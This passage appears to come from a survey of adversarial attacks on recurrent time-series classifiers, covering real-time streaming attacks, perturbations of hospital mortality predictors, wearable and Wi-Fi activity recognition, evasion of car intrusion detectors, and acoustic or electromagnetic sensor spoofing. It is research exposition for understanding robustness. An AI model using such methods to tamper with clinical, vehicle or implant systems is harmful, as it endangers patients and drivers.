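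## Can a signal be attacked while it is still arriving?

Most of the attacks so far start from a complete recording. To compute the gradient for the first reading in the wristband's window, the attacker needs all 128 readings, and by then the movement is over. An attacker who acts during the movement cannot change the readings that the network has already processed or see the ones still to come.

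*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting trade-off. The attacker can change only readings that have not yet arrived, so waiting to see more of the signal leaves less of it to change.

### Why an early change still matters

Many live systems give a new label after every reading instead of one label at the end. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, formulated the attacker's problem for recurrent networks of this kind. Let $a_i$ be the label the attacker wants after reading $i$, and let $\ell(h_i, a_i)$ be a loss that is small when the network gives that label. At step $t$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta_t$ that solves

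$$\min_{\|\delta_t\| \leq \varepsilon} \; \underbrace{\ell(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{current}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \ell(h_i, a_i)}_{\text{future, not yet seen}}$$

Losses from earlier steps drop out because the attacker can no longer affect them. Future losses depend on readings that have not arrived, but they also depend on $\delta_t$, because each hidden state feeds into the next. In the three-step network from earlier, lowering only the first reading by 0.1 lowers the first state from 0.291 to 0.197, the second from 0.132 to 0.058 and the third from 0.203 to 0.145.

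A classifier that gives one label at the end is a special case in which only the last loss counts. The current loss term is zero until the final reading, so before then the attacker can gain only by changing the hidden state.

In Joe and colleagues' study, the attacker sees each reading before changing it, and so has to intercept readings on their way to the network. Gong and colleagues' attacker instead plays noise near a microphone. Computing and playing the noise takes $d$ steps, so the change at step $t$ can depend only on the signal up to step $t - d - 1$.

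When windows overlap, the same reading appears in several of them, so an attacker may be able to change it more than once. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) distinguishes an attacker who can change each reading only once from one who can change it again in every window. Someone who tampers with the wristband's sensor can change each reading only once. To change it repeatedly, they would need access to the windows after the software has cut them.

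*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter rule to a classifier that helps align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each attacked window could differ from the previous one only in its newest reading and the change made to that reading. Some wrong labels still persisted across neighbouring windows, but the study doesn't report how often. This classifier and those of Kumar and colleagues were all convolutional.

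### Learning from an attacker who sees everything

Gong and colleagues built the forerunner of these attacks. It targeted a convolutional network that recognised ten spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker could play five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, and had to decide when to play them.

They first created an "expert" that had access to the whole recording. It tried many combinations of five moments for sending bursts, checked the victim model's confidence in the original label, and kept refining the combinations that lowered that confidence most. They then trained a second network to predict the expert's choices from only the part of the recording received so far. This network had three LSTM layers, so the recurrent network here was the attacker's. It updated its prediction every 0.01 seconds, and the attack sent a burst as soon as a predicted moment arrived.

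The live attack changed up to 43.5% of the labels, compared with 90.5% for the expert. Its bursts were 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's choices on average, but even with the full recording, the network's predictions were off by 0.1091 seconds. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation rather than from having to act early. Imitation was hard partly because the expert's random search could choose different moments for the same recording.

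Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, attacked a recurrent victim, the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They did without an expert and trained a generator directly to increase DeepSpeech's loss. From the last two seconds of speech, it produces half a second of noise for words that the speaker has not yet said. They measured the share of words that DeepSpeech got wrong:

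| Attack | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| PGD on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% |
| Generator that forecasts the noise | 80.2% |
| PGD with the whole recording | 100.9% |

The last figure exceeds 100% because inserted words also count as errors. PGD did poorly on live speech because it fitted the noise to sounds that had already passed. The generator's noise depended on the speaker. When Chiquier and colleagues swapped the noise between recordings, the error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. These figures measure transcription errors, so they cannot be converted into success rates for attacks on a classifier.

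### Forecasting the next readings

Joe and colleagues forecast the signal instead of the perturbation. They compare four attacks, all with full access to the victim's weights.

The greedy attack, used as a lower reference, minimises only the current loss, much like the step-by-step control rule of Deka and colleagues. The upper reference is the clairvoyant attack, which uses the true future readings that no live attacker could have.

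Between these two lies the Predictive Attack. At each step it works as follows:

1. A separate recurrent network, which the attacker has trained on examples of the same kind of stream, forecasts the next $K$ readings. The forecast is partly random, so the attacker can average over several possible futures.
2. The attacker runs the victim forward from its present state, through the current reading and the forecast ones.
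3. PGD adjusts the perturbations for all these readings to reduce the total loss.
4. The attacker applies only the perturbation for the current reading, then repeats the process when the next reading arrives.

The fourth attack, IID (independent and identically distributed), replaces the forecast with readings drawn at random from past data. It ignores the order of the signal but still accounts for how a change made now carries forward through the hidden state.

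At the largest budget tested on each classification dataset, the Predictive Attack reached on average 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate and 138% of the greedy attack's. The 98% may overstate how close the Predictive Attack comes to the clairvoyant attack at smaller budgets, because differences between attacks tend to shrink when the budget is large. The IID attack reached 93% of the Predictive Attack's rate, so most of the improvement over the greedy attack did not require an accurate forecast.

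The three-step network with a recurrent weight of −0.8 shows how this is possible. Lowering the second reading, as the greedy attacker does, is a mistake whatever the third reading is, so an attacker who guessed the third reading at random would still find the right direction. In a larger network, the best direction can depend on later readings, which makes a good forecast more useful. Joe and colleagues found that increasing the forecast length $K$ improved results only up to a point, after which the forecasts became too inaccurate to help.

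A recent attack on speech recognition also did well without an accurate forecast. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict a speaker's next words and passed the prediction to a noise generator. After one second of speech and with no delay, the victim got 35.6% of words wrong. The error rate was only 23.5% when the generator received the victim's own transcript of the coming words instead. A half-second delay reduced the error rate with predicted words from 35.6% to 16.3%, which was lower than the same generator achieved without any text. The victims were Transformers, so the result is weak evidence about recurrent networks.

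### Results on hospital and walking data

Two of the classification tasks use measurements of people. In one, an LSTM predicts every hour whether a hospital patient will die, using 48 hourly records with 76 inputs each. In the other, an LSTM identifies which of 22 people is walking from 50 three-axis acceleration readings. Joe and colleagues scaled all inputs to between 0 and 1 and chose target labels that changed during the sequence. Their success rate is the share of time steps at which the network gave the target label:

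| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Greedy | Predictive | Predictive, poor forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.15 | 52% | 85% | 80% |
| Identifying walkers | 0.3 | 28% | 34% | 25% |

To produce the poor forecasts, they mixed 40% random values into the predicted readings. They conclude that their attack still beats the greedy one with these forecasts, but for the walkers it does worse than the greedy one. An attacker who plans around a wrong forecast can give up success at the current step and gain nothing later.

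The rates are percentages of time steps, so they do not show how many sequences the attacker controlled. The 34% for the walkers is an average of 17 readings out of 50. An application that took the most frequent label over all 50 might still identify the right person. For mortality, 85% is about 41 of the 48 hours, which a doctor following the predictions would find hard to ignore.

The measure also counts steps at which the network would have output the target label without an attack. This matters most for mortality prediction, which has only two labels. If each label is the target half the time, a network that always outputs the same label scores 50%, so the greedy attack's 52% may reflect almost no influence. With 22 walkers, chance matches are much rarer, and 34% is well above the chance rate. But that network was weak even without an attack, identifying the right walker only 61% of the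 time.

The changes allowed to the walking data were also very large. If the scale from 0 to 1 covered accelerations from −2 g to +2 g, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 would let the attacker change each reading by up to 1.2 g, more than the pull of gravity. A change of that size could easily make one person's walk look like another's.

Joe and colleagues also tested a grey-box attacker, who computes the perturbations on a substitute model with the victim's architecture. For mortality, the success rate fell only from 85% to 75%. For the walkers, at the even larger budget of 0.5, it fell from 54% to 21%. The four classification tasks also include images of digits and clothing, which the network reads column by column. Across all four tasks, the grey-box success rate averaged 63% of the white-box rate.

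### Is the attack fast enough?

A live attacker has to finish computing each change before the network needs the reading. Joe and colleagues measured how long the Predictive Attack took per step to reach 90% of its best performance:

| Stream | Computing time per step | Time between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 0.03 s | 1 hour |
| Energy use of a building | 0.05 s | 10 minutes |
| Camera images for steering | 0.25 s | 0.03 s |

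The attack had ample time on the two slow streams but was about eight times too slow for the camera. The paper reports no time for the walkers. Our wristband takes a reading every 0.02 seconds, so even the fastest time in the table would be too slow. Faster hardware or a smaller forecasting network could make the attack fast enough. An attacker could also forecast further ahead and compute several changes at once, but those changes would rely on older readings.

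The imitation attack of Gong and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs only one pass through a trained network. Joe and colleagues compared it with their own Predictive Attack on recurrent victims, counting only the last label. The Predictive Attack reached between 88% and 100% of the expert's performance, depending on the test, while imitation reached between 24% and 94%. Solving the optimisation at every step gave better results, but the attacker needs enough time between readings to do it.

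### Choosing when to attack

An attacker may prefer to change only a few readings, since every change risks detection. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) compare choosing which ones to hiring from a queue of candidates when every decision is final. Their attacker watches the first part of a stream without acting, notes how vulnerable the best targets were, and then attacks later items that are at least as vulnerable. They tested this on image classifiers, where attacking one image does not affect the next. In a recurrent network, each change also alters the hidden state, which changes how vulnerable later readings are.

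Joe and colleagues can also control when the errors occur, by giving some time steps more weight than others in their objective. In one test, they concentrated the errors in the last quarter of the sequence. In another, they aimed for a sudden jump in a car's steering angle, and the largest error stood out from the average about twice as much as it did in their ordinary attack.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks selected steps in streams of household electricity use. The target model was a one-dimensional convolutional network that predicts the next value, not a recurrent classifier. At each step, a separate component gives a range that should contain the true value. The attacker perturbs the input only when this range is among the widest in recent steps, which happens at fewer than 10% of steps. A wide range normally indicates uncertainty, although the paper describes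 it as a sign of confidence. In effect, the attacker waits until the prediction is most uncertain, often around peaks in demand.

On the attacked steps, the selective attack produced prediction errors up to 2.17 times as large as a non-selective attack did on one dataset, and up to 2.42 times as large on another. The non-selective attack comes from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2024), which used an LSTM to predict power consumption. The selective-attack study does not report the error on the same steps without an attack, so these ratios do not measure how much damage the attack did. Steps with wide ranges are probably hard to predict even without an attack.

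The effect of the budget supports this suspicion. On the first dataset, tripling the budget $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the selective attack's error only from 0.280 to 0.310 with iterative FGSM, while the non-selective attack's error more than doubled, from 0.129 to 0.287. If the perturbations had caused most of the error on the selected steps, tripling the budget should have raised that error more.

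Even a clean measurement of this kind would not give a success rate for classifiers, because in regression every small change to the input adds to the error, while a label stays the same until the input crosses a boundary. Waiting for a good moment should still help against classifiers. For the wristband, that moment might come as the wearer stands up and starts to walk, when the two labels have nearly equal probabilities. A very small change could then decide between them, but the correct label would also be unclear for that brief period.

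## What has been shown on wearable, clinical and vehicle data?

Researchers have attacked recurrent networks on patient records, body sensors, Wi-Fi signals, vehicle networks and handwriting. One kind of mistake is often much easier to cause than another, and in many applications it matters which. A hospital model that misses a dying patient usually does more harm than one that raises a false alarm, and someone who tampers with a car wants its intrusion detector to miss the tampering.

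### Hospital records

*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) attacked an LSTM that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. The LSTM reads 48 hourly values of six vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory values, such as sodium. The data were 37,559 records from the critical care units of one hospital, and 11.1% of these patients died.

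The LSTM had an AUC of 0.909, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 91% of the time. It predicted 81% of the deaths, but only 41% of its predictions of death were correct.

The attacker has full access to the model and tries to change as few entries as possible. For a record $X$ with predicted label $y$ and desired label $\tilde{y}$, the attack minimises

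$$\max\left\{ z_y(\tilde{X}) - z_{\tilde{y}}(\tilde{X}),\; -\kappa \right\} + \lambda \|\tilde{X} - X\|_1,$$

where $\tilde{X}$ is the altered record and $z$ is the network's raw score for a label. The first term falls until the desired label leads by $\kappa$, which is usually 0. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. After each gradient step, the attack shrinks every change by $\lambda$ and resets any change smaller than $\lambda$ to zero, so most entries keep their original values.

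A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer but bigger changes. Sun and colleagues therefore ran the attack with several values of $\lambda$ and kept the record with the lowest score

$$D = \sqrt{M^2 + 2P^2},$$

where $M$ is the largest change and $P$ is the share of entries changed. They doubled the weight of $P$ because they cared more about changing few entries. But for a typical result, with $M = 0.15$ and $P = 0.03$, the largest change still accounts for 93% of the sum under the root.

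The attacks targeted only patients whom the LSTM had classified correctly. For more than half of the survivors, altering about 3% of the entries (27 of 912), each by at most 0.15 of the variable's range, changed the prediction to "deceased". Changing "deceased" to "alive" was harder, which is fortunate because a missed death is worse than a false alarm. Most of the model's alarms were false even without an attack.

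The paper doesn't give the variables' ranges, but its outlier removal limits them. It discards readings more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third, so the remaining readings span at most four interquartile ranges. A change of 0.15 of that span is at most 0.6 of an interquartile range. If we assume that the middle half of heart rates lay between 75 and 100 beats per minute, the attacker could change a heart rate by up to 15 beats per minute. Ward staff would be unlikely to find a rise from 80 to 95 for an hour surprising. In their streaming attack on hospital data, Joe and colleagues also used a limit of 0.15, but did not try to keep the number of changed entries small.

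Sun and colleagues scored how sensitive each measurement was to attack. For each time point in the 48 hours, they multiplied the largest change to the measurement in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed it, then added the results. Sodium, carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate scored highest when the attack changed the prediction from "alive" to "deceased", and creatinine, sodium and lactate scored highest for the reverse. Temperature was near the bottom in both cases. One unusual patient can raise a score considerably because it uses the largest change instead of a typical one.

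For one survivor, the attack raised the carbon dioxide pressure and lowered sodium and creatinine. Doctors usually worry about high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys, so lowering it would not normally make a patient look sicker. This suggests that the attack exploited a quirk of the network, though it is only one case.

The attack mostly changed recent hours, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how an LSTM retains and discards information. Padding may also contribute. The median record was 32 hours long, and they filled the missing hours at the start with a placeholder, so about half of the records had at least 16 hours with no data to attack. They also replaced missing measurements with the patient's own average, so the result of a single blood test would be copied into the other hours. The attacker could change the value in just one hour, whereas an error in the test itself would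 affect all of them.

### One hacked sensor out of three

The attacks on activity and gesture recognition in earlier sections could change every channel. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, 2022), volunteers wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, and the attacker could read and change only the ankle data. The LSTM recognised 12 activities from ten-second windows of 500 readings.

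At each step, a generator network $G$ adds a change to the hacked channels:

$$x'_t = x_t + B \odot G(\dot{x}_{0:t})$$

Here $\dot{x}_{0:t}$ is the ankle data received so far, and $B$ is 1 for ankle channels and 0 for all others. The attacker trains $G$ using the LSTM's weights, but this also requires chest and wrist data, which the attacker does not have. A second network, trained on recordings of other people to learn how the sensors relate, therefore estimates the chest and wrist data from the ankle data. The attacker also needs ankle recordings of the person under attack.

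With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, Kurniawan and colleagues could make the LSTM output an activity they chose by changing only the ankle data, so two untouched sensors were not enough to protect the model. An attacker who had hacked the chest sensor instead might have had less influence, because the full model probably relied heavily on the ankle data. When they trained models on one device at a time, the ankle model was more accurate than the others.

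### Wi-Fi sensing

A Wi-Fi receiver can recognise a person's activities without a device on the body, because movement changes how radio waves travel through a room. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) attacks a bidirectional LSTM that classifies activities from these changes. The attacker in this setting may be someone who does not want to be monitored.

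In the main test, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model with the same architecture and sampling rate as the victim, which favours the attacker. The attack also worked against an attention-based model and a Transformer, even though the substitute was a bidirectional LSTM. An attack counts as successful only if it reduces the classifier to random guessing. The perturbation strength this requires depends on the activity, so *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* suggests adjusting the power for each activity.

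Some of the competing attacks use the full recording of an activity and concentrate their power on a few important moments. One of them puts most of its power between time steps 40 and 60. To hit those moments, a live attacker would have to know when the movement began.

### Messages inside a car

The electronic units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. The network does not check who sent a message, so an attacker who controls one unit can imitate another. Intrusion detectors look for messages that do not fit the traffic around them. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors: two LSTMs and two GRUs of different sizes, an LSTM-based autoencoder called CANdito, and a small non-recurrent network.

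The LSTMs and GRUs read 39 messages and predict the next one. If the actual message differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The attacker starts with harmful messages and adjusts them until this difference falls below the threshold. Longari and colleagues did this with DeepFool and two versions of iterative FGSM. They rounded every result so it could be sent as a real message, and did not change legitimate messages.

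Their results table covers every combination of detector and attack. The detection rates here are for the smaller LSTM, using whichever algorithm worked best with full (white-box) access. For the black-box column, the attacker ran the same algorithm on another LSTM of the same design, trained on separate data. The last column is the largest change the white-box attack made to any signal in a message, as a share of that signal's range, averaged over all messages.

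| Harmful messages | Unmodified | White-box | Black-box | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 89% | 29% | 68% | 0.79 |
| Gradual change of one signal | 63% | 17% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Gradual change to zero | 53% | 18% | 18% | 0.15 |
| Replay in place of real messages | 27% | 9% | 17% | 0.16 |
| Replay between real messages | 66% | 21% | 47% | 0.08 |
| False engine speed | 100% | 68% | 56% | 0.00 |
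| False gear | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0.20 |

The first five rows use simulated attacks on recordings from one car, and the last two use real attacks from another dataset. The detector was not very reliable to begin with. On the simulated attacks, 15% to 45% of its alarms were correct.

The random messages evaded the LSTM only after an average change of 0.79, which left almost nothing of the original. Even a change of 0.13 is large for some signals. Manufacturers rarely publish what each signal means, but if one carried speed on a scale from 0 to 250 km/h, 0.13 would be about 33 km/h.

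Adjusting messages to evade the detector can also make the attack harmless. When Longari and colleagues plotted the adjusted messages, some were so close to what the real unit would have sent that the car would have behaved normally. These messages still count as successes for the attacker in the detection rate.

Several attacks barely reduced detection. Under both versions of iterative FGSM, every detector still caught 100% of the false engine speed and gear messages. On random values, the best attack with full access lowered CANdito's detection rate only from 98% to 89%. Averaged over all seven kinds of message and all three algorithms, white-box attacks lowered the detection rate by about 5 percentage points for CANdito and about 24 for the smaller LSTM. CANdito is also recurrent, so its resistance must come from something other than recurrence. It reconstructs whole windows that do not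 overlap, and Longari and colleagues note that its design keeps it from relying too much on the latest messages.

The engine speed result shows that white-box tests can overestimate a model's robustness. Black-box attacks evaded the smaller LSTM more often than white-box ones, and messages computed on the network without recurrence evaded it even more often, reducing detection to 15%. The changes to these messages were so small that they round to zero. The white-box search therefore missed harmful inputs very close to the original messages. Misleading gradients or a poor step size could be the cause, as with the LSTM on the PowerCons data.

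Having the detector's training data helped the attacker little in the experiments by Longari and colleagues. DeepFool lowered detection by an average of 31 percentage points in the white-box setting. It lowered detection by about 10 points both in the grey-box setting, where the attacker has the training data but not the detector's architecture, and in the black-box setting. However, the black-box attacker's data came from the same dataset as the detector's, so an attacker who could only record data from a similar car might do worse.

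In some grey-box tests, detection went up. For gradual changes to zero, messages computed on CANdito appeared to raise the smaller LSTM's detection rate from 53% to 67%. Longari and colleagues suggest that the perturbations can make an attack more conspicuous. That is hard to believe here, because the average change was less than 0.005. A mismatch between the messages used with and without the perturbation seems more likely.

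Computing a perturbation takes longer than the gap between messages, so Longari and colleagues also tested sequences prepared in advance. For two of the 12 types of message they studied, whose signals change slowly, about 95% of the prepared sequences worked when an average of 38 preceding messages matched the original recording. For the other ten types, suitable moments to use a prepared sequence were rare.

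An LSTM that monitored in-vehicle Ethernet, a faster kind of network, did much worse. Longari and colleagues report that Li and colleagues used FGSM and its iterative version to reduce the share of attacks the LSTM detected from about 98% to as little as 2%.

### Aircraft and power grids

Aircraft broadcast their position, speed and altitude, and anomaly detectors can check these messages for signs of tampering. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models* attacked an LSTM, a GRU and an LSTM encoder-decoder with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The perturbations caused more false alarms but also helped the detectors catch real anomalies.

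The direction of the attack probably explains both results. An untargeted attack increases the model's error, and these detectors treat a large error as a sign of an anomaly, so the perturbation makes all messages look more suspicious, including false ones. To hide a false position, an attacker would have to reduce the error instead, as the attacks on car networks did. The results shown for these three models come from one flight of 242 messages, too few to estimate a general success rate.

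*AI-driven cybersecurity framework for anomaly detection in power systems* reports that FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 99.80% to 95.15%. The test set apparently had 495 samples, so errors rose from one to 24. A stronger attack might have caused many more.

### Pen trajectories

A tablet records handwriting as a series of pen positions. Slightly changing each position makes the line jitter visibly. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) describes an attack that changes the timing instead. The attack inserts one new point and deletes an existing one, so the number of points stays the same, and repeats this until the label changes or it reaches a limit.

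Suppose a pen moves in a straight line through the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The attack could insert a point at 0.5 and delete the one at 4, which gives 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The line on the page is the same, but four of the six values have changed, three of them by a full unit, which would be a large perturbation under an $L_\infty$ budget.

To choose the points, the attack uses the internal features of a convolutional network to estimate how much each one supports the correct label. It then deletes the point with the most support and inserts a new one halfway between two neighbours with little support. The recurrent victim model, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM, received only the finished series, and the attacker had one attempt and no feedback.

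The table gives the LSTM's accuracy on handwritten digits, letters and 3,755 Chinese characters. The "smoothed" attack is a version of iterative FGSM that averages the gradient over neighbouring points to improve transfer.

| Characters | No attack | PGD | Smoothed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.8% | 95.1% | 80.6% | 70.2% |
| Capital letters | 97.7% | 92.5% | 78.8% | 60.3% |
| Small letters | 96.5% | 93.6% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
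| Chinese characters | 96.5% | 89.7% | 94.2% | 53.6% |

Of the characters that the LSTM originally classified correctly, the timing attack changed the label of at least 29% of the digits, 38% of the letters and 44% of the Chinese characters. PGD hardly transferred. On digits, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 12.4% but left the LSTM's at 95.1%.

PGD could move each coordinate by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or up to 0.03 for Chinese characters. If a character fills that scale and is 10 millimetres wide, these limits are 0.5 and 0.15 millimetres. The timing attack has no such limit, so the two attacks were not equally constrained.

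Tamura and colleagues suggest that their attack transfers well because it targets the parts of a character that any network needs to recognise it. But people may need those parts too. Deleting a point at a corner cuts the corner off, and after many deletions the character may look different. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the altered digits scored 0.75 and the letters 0.81. These scores were better than PGD's, but Tamura and colleagues did not test whether people could still read the characters, which they leave to future work.

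They also say their attack transfers better to a second convolutional network than to other designs. This holds for digits but not for small letters, where the LSTM's accuracy fell to 59.7% and the second convolutional network's only to 70.5%. They did not attack the LSTM directly, so a white-box attack on it might do considerably more damage.

### Domains without a recurrent victim

In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) examined whether a perturbation computed on one activity recogniser would fool another that differed in model type, users, sensor position or dataset. This is the most detailed study of transfer between wearables, but it did not include a recurrent network.

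The first comparison used perturbations computed on a small dense network to attack five simpler classifiers, such as decision trees. These models read 45 summary statistics per window, and the attacker changed the statistics instead of the signal. With a budget of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, iterative FGSM fooled a support vector machine on 84.78% of samples from the phone dataset in our example. When the attack targeted the label "sitting", the success rate was 35%. On recordings from daily life, the untargeted rate was 52.11% and the targeted rate was 0.09%.

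Sah and Ghasemzadeh define success as the share of all samples that end up mislabelled, which should include errors the classifier makes without an attack. Yet C&W's success rate against the same support vector machine on the phone data was only 7.57%, although the classifier mislabelled about 24% of unperturbed samples. Sah and Ghasemzadeh probably left out some samples that were already misclassified.

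The other comparisons used convolutional networks that read raw accelerations. Untargeted perturbations transferred well between groups of users, but targeted ones mostly failed. The results for sensor positions were mixed:

| Perturbation computed for | Tried on | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Left ankle | up to 40% | almost 0% |
| Right wrist | Chest | over 90% | up to 80% |
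| Left ankle | Right wrist | up to 98% | 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that perturbations transfer better between sensors that are close together. The targeted results fit this conclusion, but the 98% transfer rate from ankle to wrist does not.

The highest transfer rates between datasets required very large perturbations. Perturbations computed with FGSM on the daily-life data fooled a model for the phone data 11.80% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 82.52% at $\varepsilon = 0.9$. If the scale covered −2 g to +2 g, those budgets would be 0.2 g and 1.8 g, and adding 1.8 g to a reading would leave the movement barely recognisable. These rates don't measure how well perturbations would transfer between two LSTMs on devices worn by different people.

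Specialised attacks on electrocardiograms (ECGs) have also mostly targeted architectures other than recurrent networks. *ECGadv* (2019) attacked a convolutional network that reads 30-second ECGs (9,000 values), using 6,081 recordings that the network had classified correctly. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) found that PGD leaves square-edged artefacts that a real heart would not produce, and developed smoother perturbations to fool its neural network.

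*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* mentions a recurrent ECG classifier that combines a residual network with a bidirectional LSTM and reached 99.20% accuracy on a standard arrhythmia dataset. The ECG200 model that Wang and colleagues attacked with TSFool was far less accurate, so the attack's success rate may not apply to a good diagnostic model.

Zhang and Wu (2019) published the first attacks on classifiers of brain signals (EEG) in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. They fooled three convolutional networks in three applications, according to *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020). *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), which tries to detect such attacks, also used three convolutional networks. None of these EEG studies attacked a purely recurrent classifier;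 the closest results are those of Shen and colleagues on LSTM hybrids.

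## Could an attacker deliver the perturbation through a real sensor?

Nearly all the attacks described so far changed numbers already stored in a file. To attack the wristband while someone wears it, an attacker has to alter the readings somewhere between the wrist and the classifier.

### From the wrist to the classifier

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. Movement deflects the mass, and a transducer turns the deflection into a voltage. An analogue-to-digital converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and rounds each sample to one of a fixed set of values. Software then filters out noise, cuts the stream into windows, normalises them, and may send them to a phone or server that runs the classifier. Radio sensing follows a similar path, which *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides into collection, preprocessing, feature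 extraction and prediction.

| Point in the path | Who could change the signal | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The wearer | Whole gestures |
| Transducer and converter | Someone nearby, using sound or electromagnetic interference | A few properties of the interfering signal |
| Wiring inside the device | The manufacturer, or anyone who can open the device | Close to single readings |
| Filtering, windowing, normalisation | Anyone who controls the software | Exact |
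| Transmission | Someone who can alter the data on the way | Exact, if the connection is not protected |
| Input to the classifier | The operator, or an intruder on the server | Exact |

An attacker who acts further along the path from the sensor to the server can control the perturbation more precisely, but is also less likely to need one. For example, an intruder on the server could often overwrite the label directly.

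If an attacker changes the signal at an early point, the change has to survive every later stage, including rounding. A 12-bit converter that covers −2 g to +2 g has steps of about 0.001 g, so a change of 0.1 g survives easily. But on a standardised sitting window, the same budget allowed a change of only 0.001 g, which is about one step and may be smaller than the sensor's own noise.

Filtering weakens fast changes. If a perturbation alternates between +0.1 g and −0.1 g from one reading to the next, averaging each reading with its two neighbours cuts it to 0.033 g. A constant shift of 0.1 g passes through this filter unchanged, but standardising the window then removes it by subtracting the mean. The attacker is left with perturbations that vary slowly within the window.

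Physics also links the channels. A wrist accelerometer at rest measures only gravity, so its three readings should have a combined magnitude of 1 g. If an attacker raises resting readings of 0, 0 and 1 g by 0.1 g each, the magnitude becomes 1.11 g, which a simple check could catch. Finally, an outsider does not know when the software starts a new window. If windows overlap by half, every reading falls in the second half of one window and the first half of the next, so a perturbation timed for one is mistimed for the other. The outsider also has to act before seeing the rest of the movement.

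### False signals in real sensors

Trippel, Weisse and colleagues showed in *WALNUT* (2017) that sound can make an accelerometer register movements that never happened. According to Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017), the researchers played a video with added tones on a phone, and a plot of its accelerometer output spelled "WALNUT". They also added false steps to a Fitbit fitness tracker. Neither attack targeted a recurrent classifier.

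*Siren Song* (2025), which used sound against the motion sensors of virtual and augmented reality headsets, describes the effect as a sum:

$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_0\, s_a(t)$$

Here $s$ is the true acceleration, $s_a$ is the false acceleration caused by the sound, and $A_0$ accounts for how much the sound weakens on its way. The false acceleration is added to the true one much as $\delta$ is added to $X$, but the attacker controls only the properties of a tone at any moment and so cannot set each of the 384 readings separately. The target was again not a class label but the headset's estimate of its own position.

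Control is also hard to maintain. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports that attackers often controlled motion sensors for only one or two seconds, and for 30 at most, because the sensors' sampling rates drift. One or two seconds is shorter than a wristband window, which lasts 2.56 seconds. Results also depend on the type of sensor. In *Injected and Delivered* (2018), attacks on real devices controlled gyroscopes in phones, scooters and headsets but could only disrupt accelerometers.

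Electromagnetic interference can have similar effects on sensors that measure very small voltages. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) showed this for microphones and implanted heart devices. According to USSLab's *Ghost Talk*, a project page from a co-author's laboratory, interference from one to two metres away in air could stop a device from pacing the heart or make it deliver a shock. In a saline bath, which imitates the body better, the range fell to about five centimetres. The attack affected the devices' own decisions about pacing and shocks, and no recurrent network was involved.

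Recent attacks on radio sensing give the attacker finer control. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, placed a panel near a Wi-Fi link and changed how the panel reflected radio waves, so that the receiver measured a recorded movement that was not taking place. When the false signal was based on a person breathing 10 times a minute, three published methods for measuring breathing rate returned 9.8 to 10.2 breaths per minute.

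Kortz and colleagues also tested a convolutional network that recognises five activities. When the attacker had an antenna in the room, the network gave 58% of the false signals the intended label, compared with 20% by chance. It correctly labelled 90.7% of the genuine recordings on which those signals were based, so delivering them as false signals reduced the success rate by about a third. When the attacker had to prepare everything in a copy of the room, the success rate was 34%.

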